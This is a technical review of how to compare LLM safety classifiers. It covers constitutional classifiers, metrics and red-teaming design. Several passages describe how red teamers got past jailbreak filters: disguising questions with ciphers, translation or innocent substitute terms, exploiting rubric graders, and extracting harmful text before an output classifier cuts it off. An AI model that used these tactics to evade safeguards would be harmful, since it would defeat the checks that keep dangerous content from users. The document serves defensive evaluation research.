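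The source of the test items can greatly affect a comparison between classifiers. Mazza and Levi trained classifiers on synthetic data, then tested them on some items that people had curated and others that a similar pipeline had generated, with people checking the generated items' labels. One task was to decide whether an AI system's research plan followed its instructions. On the human-curated plans, their 14-billion-parameter classifier scored 92% and GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, scored 80%. On the generated plans, the scores were 98% and 58%, so the lead grew from 12 points to 40. The generated plans evidently weren't neutral, even though they used different seeds and topics from the training data. On the other three tasks, the lead changed by no more than three points, so the problem doesn't always arise, but an experimenter can't know in advance whether it will.

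To keep the test neutral, an independent panel could first write a short brief defining harm, for instance that an answer is harmful if it would materially help a non-expert make a chemical weapon. The developers would write both their constitution and their bare instruction to meet that brief. The panel would then collect its own test cases and label them without seeing either document. It should also reserve some topics for testing before anyone generates training data. *AdaGuard* reserves 20 harm categories in this way, so that no policy description written for them could reach the training set.

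Experts will disagree about some cases. In Feng and colleagues' study, two software engineers agreed on the complete list of omitted steps 82.2% of the time before they discussed their differences, and the team discarded cases that remained ambiguous. Discarding them makes the labels cleaner, but in a test of constitutions it would remove many of the borderline cases where detailed rules ought to help most. It would be better to keep these cases and report their results separately.

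Someone also has to judge whether each attack succeeded, and this is usually another language model. In Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the expected success rate is

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate and TPR and FPR are the judge's own true-positive and false-positive rates. They give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge recognises 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures on the first system, but 90% and 30% on the second.

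Using the same guarded model in every arm reduces the risk that the judge will be more accurate for some arms than for others, but doesn't remove it. A classifier that stops an answer halfway leaves a fragment, which may be harder to judge than a full answer or a refusal. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking the judge's accuracy separately for each system, which here means having experts grade a sample of answers from every arm.

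### Giving every arm an equally good attacker

A fixed set of old jailbreaks is a weak test of a new defence. Researchers learned this from image classifiers, which attackers can fool with small changes to a picture. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues observed that other researchers quickly showed that most proposed defences were ineffective. They advised assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) applied this approach to thirteen defences, with new attacks for each.

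*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) calls the state of testing for language model defences "strictly *worse*" than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier, because most defences no longer face strong attacks tailored to them. It recommends scaling the attacker's effort to the defence and including human attackers. However, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that many researchers will lack the resources or the incentive to test other people's defences. *Position* (2025), an essay on the field's lack of progress, counts external classifiers among the defences whose security nobody can quantify formally, so mathematical analysis can't replace this testing.

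Unequal attacks can reverse the result of the comparison. Suppose attackers spend a month on the constitution arm and the experimenter then replays their best prompts against the human-label arm. The human-label arm will probably look stronger than it is, because nobody designed those prompts to beat it. Sharma and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested their improved system on prompts that red teamers (people paid to attack a system to test it) had written against the earlier one. They cautioned that the results might not be fully representative, since nobody had targeted the improved system.

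The number of attempts also has to match. If an attack has a 1% chance of working each time, an attacker who tries it 10 times succeeds at least once in about 10% of cases, and one who tries it 392 times succeeds in 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues found this mismatch in a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, which scored a single answer per question for one method and the best of 392 for the other.

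Attackers in each arm also need the same information and incentives. In Anthropic's first test, red teamers received a description of the system and, for most of the programme, one retry after learning which of their answers had met the standard for payment. They could earn up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many of ten questions it answered, but an answer qualified for payment once it had half the detail of an unrestricted model's. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that larger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. If the arms offered different feedback or bounties, the results would partly measure the attackers' motivation.

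In one workable design, every attacker tries every arm, in random order, for the same number of hours. With ten target questions, each person could get two per arm, with the pairs rotated so that each question appears equally often in each arm. The rotation matters because some questions are much harder than others. In Anthropic's test, attackers broke the most resistant question in four reports and the easiest in more than 30. Random order helps balance what people learn on one arm and carry over to the next.

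The experimenter should also plot success against effort. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps an automated attack takes, to check that its success rate has stopped rising. For human attackers, the experimenter should record progress hour by hour. If attackers are still finding new weaknesses in one arm when time runs out, the final score understates that arm's vulnerability.

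Human red teaming is too scarce to use on every combination of arm and compute level. Sharma and colleagues estimate that their red teamers spent about 4,720 hours. Split evenly across five arms at three compute levels, the same effort would give each of the 15 combinations about 315 hours. A realistic plan might use automated attacks on all 15, tuned separately for each, and reserve human red teamers for the five arms at one compute level.

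### How many runs, and how many conversations?

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A random seed is a number that fixes those choices, and two classifiers trained on the same data with different seeds will catch slightly different attacks. Suppose the true-positive rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With one run per arm, the difference between two arms has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points. Five runs per arm reduce it to about 2.5. The synthetic arms should use a newly generated dataset for each run, because the generator's output varies too. With four trained arms, three compute levels and five seeds, the experiment needs 60 training runs, plus any for a second checkpoint.

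False positives are so rare that measuring them takes a lot of data. The usual formula for the number of conversations is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / E²

where p is the expected rate and E is the margin of error, both written as fractions. To measure a rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 points, p is 0.001 and E is 0.0005, which gives about 15,400 harmless conversations. Only about 15 of them would be false positives. Narrowing the margin to 0.01 points would take 25 times as many, or roughly 384,000. A small test with a perfect score proves less than it seems to, since a classifier that flags none of 3,000 conversations could still have a true rate of 0.1%.

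Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations, or 19 extra refusals. The 95% interval is about 0.2 to 0.55 points. Another classifier that added 0.25 or 0.5 points on a sample of that size would be hard to tell apart from Anthropic's.

Running every arm on the same conversations makes it easier to tell a real difference from chance. For example, one classifier might flag 15 of 15,000 harmless conversations and another 24, with 13 flagged by both. If those counts came from separate samples, a gap that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. When the conversations are shared, only the disagreements matter. The first classifier alone flagged 2 and the second alone flagged 11, and a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

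A large number of attacks can make a test seem more precise than it is. Sharma and colleagues' held-out test had 5,681 jailbreak attempts, but they all targeted the same ten questions. If the attempts were independent, a 95% block rate would have a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. But attempts on the same question tend to succeed or fail together, and even a modest correlation of 0.05 within each question would widen the margin to about 3 points. Adding new questions would improve the test more than adding more variations on the old ones.

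Five arms can be paired in ten ways, which makes 30 comparisons across three compute levels. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two of these would look significant even if all the arms were equally good. The experimenter should therefore name the main comparison before the test begins, and here it should be the constitution arm against the bare-instruction arm.

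## Which metrics reveal a difference in robustness?

Studies of safety classifiers often sum up performance with the F1 score alone, which can obscure large differences in false alarms. On a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, F1 barely changes when a classifier's false alarms fall by 90%, and it can even be higher for the less useful classifier. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for classifiers that screen the prompts, reasoning and answers of AI models, nevertheless describes F1 as "a reliable indicator" of correct safety judgements.

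### Why F1 can mislead

F1 combines two measures. Recall is another name for the true-positive rate. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful. F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that is low if either measure is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose classifiers A and B each catch 95% of harmful items, but A wrongly flags 1% of harmless items and B only 0.1%. On a benchmark with 1,000 items of each kind, each catches 950 harmful items, while A raises 10 false alarms and B raises 1. Their precision is 0.990 and 0.999, and their F1 scores are 0.969 and 0.974, which would look nearly equal in most results tables.

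On a real service, perhaps 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful. At that rate, a million exchanges contain 100 harmful ones, and both classifiers catch 95 of them. But A also flags about 10,000 harmless exchanges, while B flags about 1,000. The table also includes a third classifier, C, which catches slightly more harmful exchanges but raises far more false alarms.

| Classifier | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | F1 on balanced benchmark | False alarms per million exchanges | Precision on the service |
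|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 1% | 0.969 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| B | 95% | 0.1% | 0.974 | About 1,000 | 8.7% |
| C | 97% | 2% | 0.975 | About 20,000 | 0.5% |

C has the highest F1. Compared with B, it catches two more harmful exchanges per million and flags about 19,000 more harmless ones.

Precision depends on how common harmful items are, and they are 5,000 times as common in the benchmark as on this service. With the service's own mix, F1 would be 0.019 for A and 0.159 for B, which does separate them. But operators rarely know what share of their traffic is harmful, and that share differs between services. True-positive and false-positive rates don't depend on the share, so reporting them separately is better.

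Accuracy, the share of all items judged correctly, is even less useful, because a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate on this service. Medical screening has the same problem. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) examines software that looks for early signs of cancer in the oesophagus. It warns that even balanced accuracy, which weights the two kinds of error equally, can make a system look more useful than it is. When disease is rare, a small false-positive rate still produces an unmanageable number of false alarms.

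### Comparing at a fixed false-positive rate

A better method is to set every classifier to the same low false-positive rate and compare how many attacks each one catches. To do this at 0.1%, a tester runs each classifier on, say, 10,000 harmless conversations and sets its threshold so that only the ten highest scores exceed it. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful items that score above that threshold.

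The choice of threshold can greatly change the share of harmful answers a classifier catches. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, tested a classifier with eight billion parameters that reasons before giving its verdict. On XSTest, one of their sets of model answers, it caught 97.4% of the harmful answers at its default threshold, with a false-positive rate of 17.9%. When they raised the threshold to lower the false-positive rate to 1%, it caught none.

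The metric also decided which version of the classifier looked better. Averaged over nine tests, the version that reasoned caught 13.8% of harmful texts at 1% false positives, and the version that didn't caught 40.0%. Accuracy ranked them the other way round. (A later section covers why reasoning has this effect.)

Even a 1% false-positive rate is loose for a filter that blocks people's requests. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), which studies how to detect text that tries to hijack an AI system's instructions, reports true-positive rates at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% because harmless prompts dominate real traffic. At 1%, an operator would still face about 10,000 false alarms per million exchanges.

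Anthropic's researchers set separate limits for different kinds of conversation. Sharma and colleagues had two thresholds to set, one for the input classifier and one for the output classifier, and many pairs of thresholds give similar false-positive rates. They tried different pairs and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits:

- on WildChat conversations with several turns, at most 0.5 percentage points more false positives than the unguarded model
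- on single-turn WildChat queries, a false-positive rate of at most 5%
- on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that often look harmful, at most 5 percentage points more than the unguarded model.

These limits suit a developer who wants the strongest system that users will tolerate. They are less suitable for comparing designs, because a system that adds 0.1 points on WildChat and one that adds 0.4 would both pass. Cunningham and colleagues aimed for a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, and a target like this is closer than a ceiling to what a matched comparison requires.

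A threshold that meets its target on one set of conversations can miss it on another. Cunningham and colleagues set both their last-generation system and their exchange classifier to a 0.1% target on WildChat, but in production the two systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of traffic, respectively. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) measures such gaps by dividing the actual false-positive rate by its target, so a score of 1 is on target. If every refusal was a false positive, the two systems scored about 0.73 and 0.38. The systems guarded different models, whose users may have sent different requests, so the gap between the scores doesn't show that the exchange classifier was inherently more lenient.

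Thresholds can also go out of date. A linear probe reads the guarded model's activations, so an update to that model can shift the probe's scores while its threshold stays the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* counts a probe as damaged if an update at least doubles its false positives or cuts them by at least half. A drop in false positives can mean that the probe now misses more attacks as well.

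Testers need to count these rates directly. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of classifiers that judge AI agents' behaviour by its similarity to known text, re-examined published software that estimated some rates by interpolating linearly between neighbouring thresholds. For one classifier, the software gave a false-positive rate of 50.0%, but the classifier had flagged only 23 of 1,500 harmless items (1.5%). Direct counting changed the false-positive rate in 19 of the 21 configurations.

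These comparisons require a score that the tester can set a threshold on, but some classifiers only answer "safe" or "unsafe". *TWGuard* (2026), which adapts a safety classifier to a local language setting, gets a score from the probability the model gives its first output token. Asking a model to state its confidence as a number works much less well. With a 32-billion-parameter model that didn't reason first, Chegini and colleagues caught 30.6% of harmful texts at 1% false positives using token probabilities, but only 10.0% using stated confidence. The two kinds of score ranked texts similarly, but so many texts probably shared the same stated value that no threshold could separate the top 1% of harmless texts from the rest. A policy-conditioned classifier whose provider returns only text could therefore do badly in a comparison because of how the tester obtained its score.

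### Log-space AUROC

A true-positive rate measured at a single strict threshold is noisy. In the example with 10,000 harmless conversations, the ten highest-scoring ones determine the threshold. With a different sample of the same size, the tester might choose a threshold whose real false-positive rate was anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%, and the true-positive rate would change with it.

Using more of the classifier's scores can reduce this noise. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under the curve, called AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. But false-positive rates below 0.1% take up only a thousandth of the horizontal axis, so performance there hardly affects the AUROC.

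Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used log-space AUROC instead. It covers only false-positive rates from 0.001 to 0.1 (0.1% to 10%) and plots them on a logarithmic axis, so the range from 0.1% to 1% gets as much space as the range from 1% to 10%. If the result is scaled so that a perfect classifier scores 1, it is

log-space AUROC = ∫ TPR(f) d(ln f) / ln(0.1 / 0.001), for f from 0.001 to 0.1

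where TPR(f) is the true-positive rate at false-positive rate f. In words, it is the average true-positive rate over that range, with each tenfold step counting equally. The table applies it to two invented classifiers, joining the points with straight lines.

| | Classifier D | Classifier E |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives | 60% | 40% |
| True-positive rate at 1% | 75% | 80% |
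| True-positive rate at 10% | 95% | 99% |
| Ordinary AUROC | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Log-space AUROC | 0.76 | 0.75 |

E has the higher ordinary AUROC, although D catches 50% more attacks than E at a 0.1% false-positive rate. D is only slightly ahead on log-space AUROC, because half of that score comes from false-positive rates between 1% and 10%, where E does better. The 20-point gap at 0.1% matters to an operator who has to stay near that rate, so it makes sense to report the detection rate there as well, with its margin of error.

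The average is less noisy because it draws on many more harmless conversations. Ten of the 10,000 determine the point at a 0.1% false positive rate, while a thousand contribute to the point at 10%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues reduced the noise further by averaging over three training runs, each with the data in a different order.

Their harmless test set included OR-Bench, and they expected far more false positives on it than in typical use. A 1% rate on that set could correspond to a much lower rate on ordinary traffic, so their range of false-positive rates may be less lenient than it looks. An experimenter who used only ordinary conversations would need to extend the range downwards, because the production systems described by Cunningham and colleagues refuse less than 0.1% of traffic.

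### How rubric grading decides that an attack succeeded

The metrics above describe the classifier alone. Attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that end in a harmful answer reaching the user, describes the whole system. A jailbreak that gets past the classifier still fails if the guarded model refuses or writes something useless. Someone has to judge the answers, and Sharma and colleagues gave this job to language models, using a method called rubric grading:

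1. A helpful-only model, which its developers trained to answer everything, answers the plain harmful question five times.
2. A language model lists the key phrases in each answer by topic, then merges the lists into one rubric of topics that recur across the answers.
3. If the attacker asked for the answer in code or another language, a model first rewrites it in plain English.
4. A grader gives the answer one point for each rubric topic it covers.
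5. The answer counts as a success if its points reach a set fraction of what the helpful-only answers scored on average.

Success rates from Anthropic's bug bounty, in which outsiders attacked the system for payment, can't be compared directly with those from the automated tests, because the two used different thresholds for success. In the bounty, an answer needed half the average rubric score of the helpful-only answers. In the automated tests it needed a quarter, and another model had to confirm that it answered the original question. If the helpful-only answers covered 8 of a rubric's 12 topics on average, the threshold would be 4 topics in the bounty and 2 in the automated tests, so an answer that covered 3 would fail in the bounty but could succeed in the automated tests.

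The choice of attacks also affects the attack success rate. For the automated tests, Sharma and colleagues removed prompts that didn't work even on a helpful-only model. Of the rest, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers. Of a sample of prompts from the bug bounty, only about 14% succeeded against a model with ordinary safety training, and about 16% against a helpful-only model. Sharma and colleagues think these rates were low because red teamers changed the meaning of the questions to get past the filter. A 2% success rate would be a much larger improvement on 86% than on 14%, so a study should also report the rate for the model without classifiers on the same prompts.

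Rubric grading can score harmless answers as harmful. Red teamers found that long answers scored well, even if they weren't useful, because they touched on many topics. Others replaced the dangerous terms in a question with innocent ones and got a general account of laboratory techniques. One such answer scored 8 points out of 12, compared with 10 for a helpful-only answer, but Sharma and colleagues judged it less useful for causing harm. They concluded that the most successful red teamers had mainly exploited the grading rather than beaten the classifiers.

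Two classifiers can look more alike than they are when the grader counts failed attacks as successes. If attacks succeed 1% of the time against one classifier and 3% against the other, but the grader wrongly counts another 3% of attempts as successes for both, the measured rates are 4% and 6%. The second classifier's rate then appears to be 1.5 times the first's, when it is actually three times as high.

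General knowledge is a particular problem when testing constitutional classifiers, because the harmless half of a constitution is partly meant to let general chemistry through. A grader that counts general chemistry as harm penalises a classifier for doing what its developers intended. Sharma and colleagues tried to prevent this by including the constitution's harmful topics in the prompt for generating rubrics and telling the model to leave out general knowledge. But the rubric and the training data then share a source, which could give the constitutional classifier the unfair advantage described earlier.

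Grading can also miss harm when an output classifier cuts off an answer halfway, because the part already shown may be dangerous. In a check on 10,000 attacks, Sharma and colleagues found that their system blocked 96.70%, but in 1.17% of all attempts the part of the answer shown before the block was harmful. Adding these to the 3.30% that were never blocked brings the possible failures to 4.47%. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, and acknowledged that this might understate the attack success rate.

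### Three meanings of robustness

Researchers call a classifier robust when it detects a fixed set of attacks, handles kinds of attack it wasn't trained on, or withstands people actively trying to beat it. A classifier can do well at one of these and badly at another.

The true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate and log-space AUROC both work well for comparing classifiers on a fixed set of attacks. The test takes few resources, is repeatable, and uses the same items for every classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compared probes and other classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, taken only from red teamers whose exchanges had never been used in training. One person's attacks tend to resemble each other, so a classifier trained on some of them would have an unfair advantage on the rest.

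Measuring generalisation requires two true-positive rates at the same threshold, one for familiar types of attack and one for unfamiliar types. The gap between them shows how much a classifier relies on having seen a type of attack before. Performance on familiar data can be a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar attacks. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a large model and found that it made much larger errors than a fully trained model on data like its training set. The two performed almost equally well on the test attacks, many of which were unfamiliar.

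Making a test set unfamiliar to a classifier is surprisingly hard. Sharma and colleagues built their held-out jailbreaks from disguises absent from the training data, yet their output classifiers did better on these than on the familiar ones. One likely reason is that the disguises were in the prompts, which an output classifier doesn't receive, so the answers it checked may still have been familiar. The researchers also suspect that the new jailbreaks led the guarded model to write worse answers, and that these looked more suspicious. Experimenters should therefore check that the text each classifier receives is new to it.

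An average over attack types can hide a serious weakness. If a classifier always catches 49 of 50 equally common disguises and always misses the other, its true-positive rate is 98%, but anyone who finds the missed disguise can get through every time. A comparison should therefore report the rate for the worst attack type alongside the average. In a related check, Sharma and colleagues found that no single disguise produced answers to all ten of their questions.

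No fixed set of test prompts can measure resistance to attackers who adapt. Measuring that resistance requires either the record of success against effort described earlier or the vulnerability discovery rate (the number of serious weaknesses found per thousand attempts), which a later section covers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that their results don't cover this kind of attack, because their red-team prompts came from people who were attacking other models and didn't know about the new detectors. The researchers think probes might compare less well under direct attack, partly because a probe is built into the model that the attacker is manipulating. Cunningham and colleagues also caution that developers who rely only on synthetic benchmarks can end up improving their scores on a limited set of cases.

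If a constitutional classifier beats a binary one on a fixed set of jailbreaks, that is evidence that it detects those jailbreaks better, but it might lose its lead once attackers have had a week to study both.

### False positives by subject

Two classifiers with the same overall false-positive rate can inconvenience very different people. Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons classifiers on harmless chemistry questions from two sources. The false-positive rate was 1.50% on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and 26.05% on GPQA, a set of difficult graduate-level questions.

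The same classifiers added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals on ordinary Claude.ai traffic, because few people ask advanced chemistry questions. If one exchange in a thousand contained such a question, wrongly blocking 26.05% of those exchanges would add 0.026 points to the overall refusal rate, even though a research chemist would have about a quarter of their questions blocked.

The exam questions in GPQA aren't typical of what chemists ask, so Sharma and colleagues also tested 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat. The guarded model refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%. That 3.4% is about nine times the increase on general traffic, but far below the GPQA figure. Sharma and colleagues attribute the high rate on GPQA to the classifiers' limited understanding of technical material. They support this with the finding that larger classifiers generally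 made fewer of these errors when robustness was held constant.

Two classifiers that flag the same share of general traffic can still differ in how often they flag harmless requests in a particular domain. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated a probe and conventional-sized external classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat traffic, and the probe still flagged more harmless scientific requests. The attack success rate measured at that setting did not reflect this difference.

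Subject-specific false-positive rates are especially relevant when comparing constitutional and binary classifiers, because a constitution's list of harmless chemistry should help most on questions that resemble dangerous ones. Such questions make up a tiny part of general traffic, so an overall rate alone could hide the main advantage of the written rules, or the fact that they hadn't helped. The tester should set the threshold once, on general traffic, and keep it fixed when measuring each subject, because resetting it for every subject would remove the difference the test is supposed to find.

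### A minimal set of results

The table lists what a study would need to report for each classifier at each compute budget. A study that includes policy-conditioned classifiers should also report a score for how consistently they follow a changed policy, which the section on those classifiers covers.

| Result | Details to include | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives | Source and number of harmless conversations, margin of error | Detection of known attacks at a realistic setting |
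| Log-space AUROC | Range of false-positive rates, number of training runs | Detection across a range of strict settings |
| True-positive rate on unfamiliar attacks | Rate on familiar attacks, rate for the worst attack type | Generalisation |
| Attack success rate | Rate for the unguarded model, grading threshold, results of expert checks | How often the whole system fails |
| Attackers' success by hours or attempts | What attackers knew, and what they were paid | Resistance to attackers who adapt |
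| Refusal rate in live use | Target rate, dates, guarded model | Whether the threshold still holds |
| False-positive rate by subject | Several subjects close to the restricted one, all at the same threshold | Who bears the cost of false alarms |

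## Does training on a constitution make a classifier of the same size more robust?

Several parts of constitutional training make a classifier more robust without making it larger. No published experiment seems to have compared a constitution with conventional labels using the same model and the same amount of data, so it is still unknown whether a constitution works better. The closest evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, who varied parts of their method one at a time.

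### From written rules to training examples

To train their chemical-weapons classifiers, Sharma and colleagues followed six steps:

1. The team writes the constitution. The harmful half covers acquiring, making and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading the controls on their sale. The harmless half has three groups of topics: ordinary chemistry, harms unrelated to chemistry (such as phishing), and everyday subjects such as gardening.
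2. A helpful-only model writes prompts for every category, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Another model filters out refusals, which even a helpful-only model sometimes produces. A refusal stored as a harmful answer would have the wrong label.
4. Augmentation turns each example into several. It translates or paraphrases the text, changes the standing instructions around it, wraps it in a known jailbreak, or combines these changes. The meaning should stay the same, so the label does too.
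5. The team adds a fixed pool of harmless prompts and answers, which came from outside contractors and not from Anthropic's users.
6. The team fine-tunes one model on the prompts and another on the answers.

Each of these examples gets its label from what the generator was asked to write, so nobody has to label them one by one. But if the generator strays from its instructions, it also produces wrong labels. Examples near the boundary between harmful and harmless help only if their labels are right. An earlier version of the system also used data from a model that invented new attacks. Sharma and colleagues dropped this source from the chemical-weapons classifiers after preliminary experiments, because its supposedly harmless examples were too close to the harmful categories and made the training data noisier.

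### Training a classifier to stop an answer partway

The input classifier learns to give its verdict as the next token, much as Llama Guard does. The output classifier has to give a score after every token, so Sharma and colleagues added a value head, a small extra layer that turns the model's activations into a number. They trained it to predict from the tokens so far whether the complete answer would be harmful. Training minimises this loss:

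L = λ × L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p_t), for t from 1 to T

T is the number of tokens in the answer, y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p_t is the predicted probability of harm after t tokens. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals −ln(p_t) for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − p_t) for a harmless one, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. L_NTP is the usual next-token prediction loss, and its weight, λ, controls how strongly training keeps the model close to ordinary language modelling.

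The simplest choice for p_t is the value head's own score at that token, s_t. But the system can't undo a decision to stop. If one score exceeds the threshold, the user loses the rest of the answer, even if every later score would have been low. The cumulative maximum, which is the highest score so far, reflects this. Sharma and colleagues moved gradually from one to the other:

p_t = (1 − ω) × s_t + ω × max(s_1, …, s_t)

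The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training.

Suppose a harmless answer has four tokens, with scores of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. With the individual scores, the cross-entropy terms add up to 1.35. With the cumulative maximum, the last three tokens all count as 0.6 and the total is 2.85, so training penalizes a brief false alarm more heavily. For a harmful answer, the cumulative maximum reduces the loss, because one high score keeps the loss low for all later tokens.

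The cumulative maximum can make training unstable because only the highest-scoring token receives a training signal. Starting with the individual token scores gives every token a signal while the value head is still learning.

None of this depends on having a constitution, because a classifier trained on human labels could use the same loss. A fair comparison would use that loss for both classifiers.

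### From 86% to 4.4%

The main automated test used classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's announcement describes a test of 10,000 synthetic prompts in which 86% of jailbreaks succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The paper gives the second figure as less than 5% and reports it for the held-out attempts, which used unfamiliar disguises. The two accounts may describe different sets of prompts, but the effect is about the same size in both.

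Sharma and colleagues built the attacks from ten questions about chemical weapons by combining techniques that each disguise a question. The techniques came from published jailbreaks, the team's own attacks on prototypes, and transformations such as ciphers and translation. The held-out set had 5,681 attempts. Some used entirely new jailbreaks, and others were written to get past a system with classifiers.

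The test also included the three pairs of prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet classifiers described earlier: zero-shot (instructions only), chain-of-thought (with written reasoning) and 32-shot (with worked examples). The paper charts their success rates without giving the numbers, but it reports that the constitutional classifiers were the most robust of all the systems. They also needed the least compute, with the 23.7% overhead calculated earlier.

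The 32-shot classifiers are the most informative of the three because their examples came from the same source as the constitutional classifiers' training data. In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues chose examples that the zero-shot classifier had misclassified, half of them harmful and half harmless, and added more and more of them to the prompt. Performance generally improved but didn't match that of the smaller, fine-tuned classifier. Fine-tuning a model on many such examples evidently works better than showing a few of them to a stronger model. The same may be true of examples that people have labelled.

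### Which ingredients make the difference?

Sharma and colleagues ran several ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system to see how much it matters. They measured robustness as the true-positive rate within a fixed limit on false positives. The last column of the table shows whether each ingredient depends on having a constitution.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Result | Specific to a constitution? |
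|---|---|---|---|
| Examples from the harmless rules, included or left out | The pool of benign texts | Over 40% more robust with them | Partly |
| One group of harmless topics left out | The pool of benign texts | Less robust whichever group was missing | Partly |
| Starting checkpoint | Data and training settings | Best with pretraining only | No |
| Model size, five versions | Amount of data and training settings | Larger models more robust | No |
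| Amount of training data | Claude 3.5 Haiku as the starting model | More data, more robust | No |
| Number of kinds of augmentation | Amount of training text, a quarter of the full set | Generally more robust with more kinds | No |

The last four rows are useful for anyone designing a classifier but provide little evidence about the effect of written rules. Translation and paraphrase work on any labelled text. The augmentation result shows that variety helps even when the amount of text stays the same. So if a constitutional classifier trained on ten kinds of disguise beat a conventional one trained on none, the disguises alone might explain the gap. A difference in starting checkpoint could also explain it.

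The first row is the closest thing to a test of the constitution. Leaving out the harmless rules, which describe what to allow, reduced the share of attacks caught because it forced a higher threshold. Suppose a classifier that has never trained on ordinary chemistry gives many harmless chemistry questions a score of 0.9. To keep false alarms within the limit, its operator has to set the threshold above 0.9, and an attack that scores 0.85 gets through. If training on harmless chemistry brings those questions down to 0.3, the operator can lower the threshold to 0.5 and catch the attack.

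The size of the benefit is unclear because "over 40%" could mean percentage points or a relative gain, such as an increase from 50% to 70%.

The benefit may have come from the extra examples rather than the rules behind them. The synthetic harmless examples may have removed a misleading clue. Without them, most of the machine-written prompts in the training data would have been harmful, and most of the harmless prompts would have come from contractors. A classifier could then lower its loss by learning to recognise machine-written text.

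*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's report on a constitutional classifier that anyone can download, describes an early version whose developers had translated only the harmful examples, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. Translating harmless examples as well reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

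The second row of the table makes this kind of explanation more plausible for Anthropic's classifiers. Removing the gardening and exercise topics made the classifiers less robust, even though those topics are far from the boundary and the pool of benign texts remained. If the rules helped only by marking the boundary, removing those topics should have had little effect. The bare-instruction control described earlier could test this.

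None of these experiments included a classifier trained on an equal amount of conventionally labelled data. All ten test questions also concerned chemical weapons, the only subject the constitution defines in detail, so the test couldn't show how the classifiers handle harms that their rules describe poorly. Sharma and colleagues advise developers to update the constitution when evaluations reveal weaknesses. That is sensible for a product, but once developers have used a test to revise the rules, its results may overstate how well those rules work against new attacks.

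### The nearest thing to a head-to-head

A limited search of research preprints found no direct comparison between constitutional and conventional training on the same base model, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest published result is in *HaloGuard 1.0*, which compares a constitutional input classifier with eight existing classifiers, several of them of similar size.

HaloGuard's constitution is far broader than Anthropic's. It has 29 files on harmful subjects and 17 on harmless ones, divided into 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, the developers wrote a harmless counterpart on the same topic that uses much of the same vocabulary. For example, the counterpart to committing arson includes forensic work on how fires start. The dataset has about 1.26 million prompts, of which 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a boundary, and 17% are everyday requests.

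| Classifier | Parameters | Average F1 on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard | 0.8 billion | 90.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 84.7 |
| HaloGuard | 4 billion | 92.1 |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 85.6 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | 87.0 |

The four-billion-parameter versions of HaloGuard and Qwen3Guard need about the same compute to read a prompt, and HaloGuard leads by 6.5 points. That lead could come from HaloGuard's newer base model family, Qwen3.5, or from differences in the source of the training data, its size, or the definition of harm it uses. Qwen3Guard is also not an example of purely conventional training, because its data combine collected and synthetic texts.

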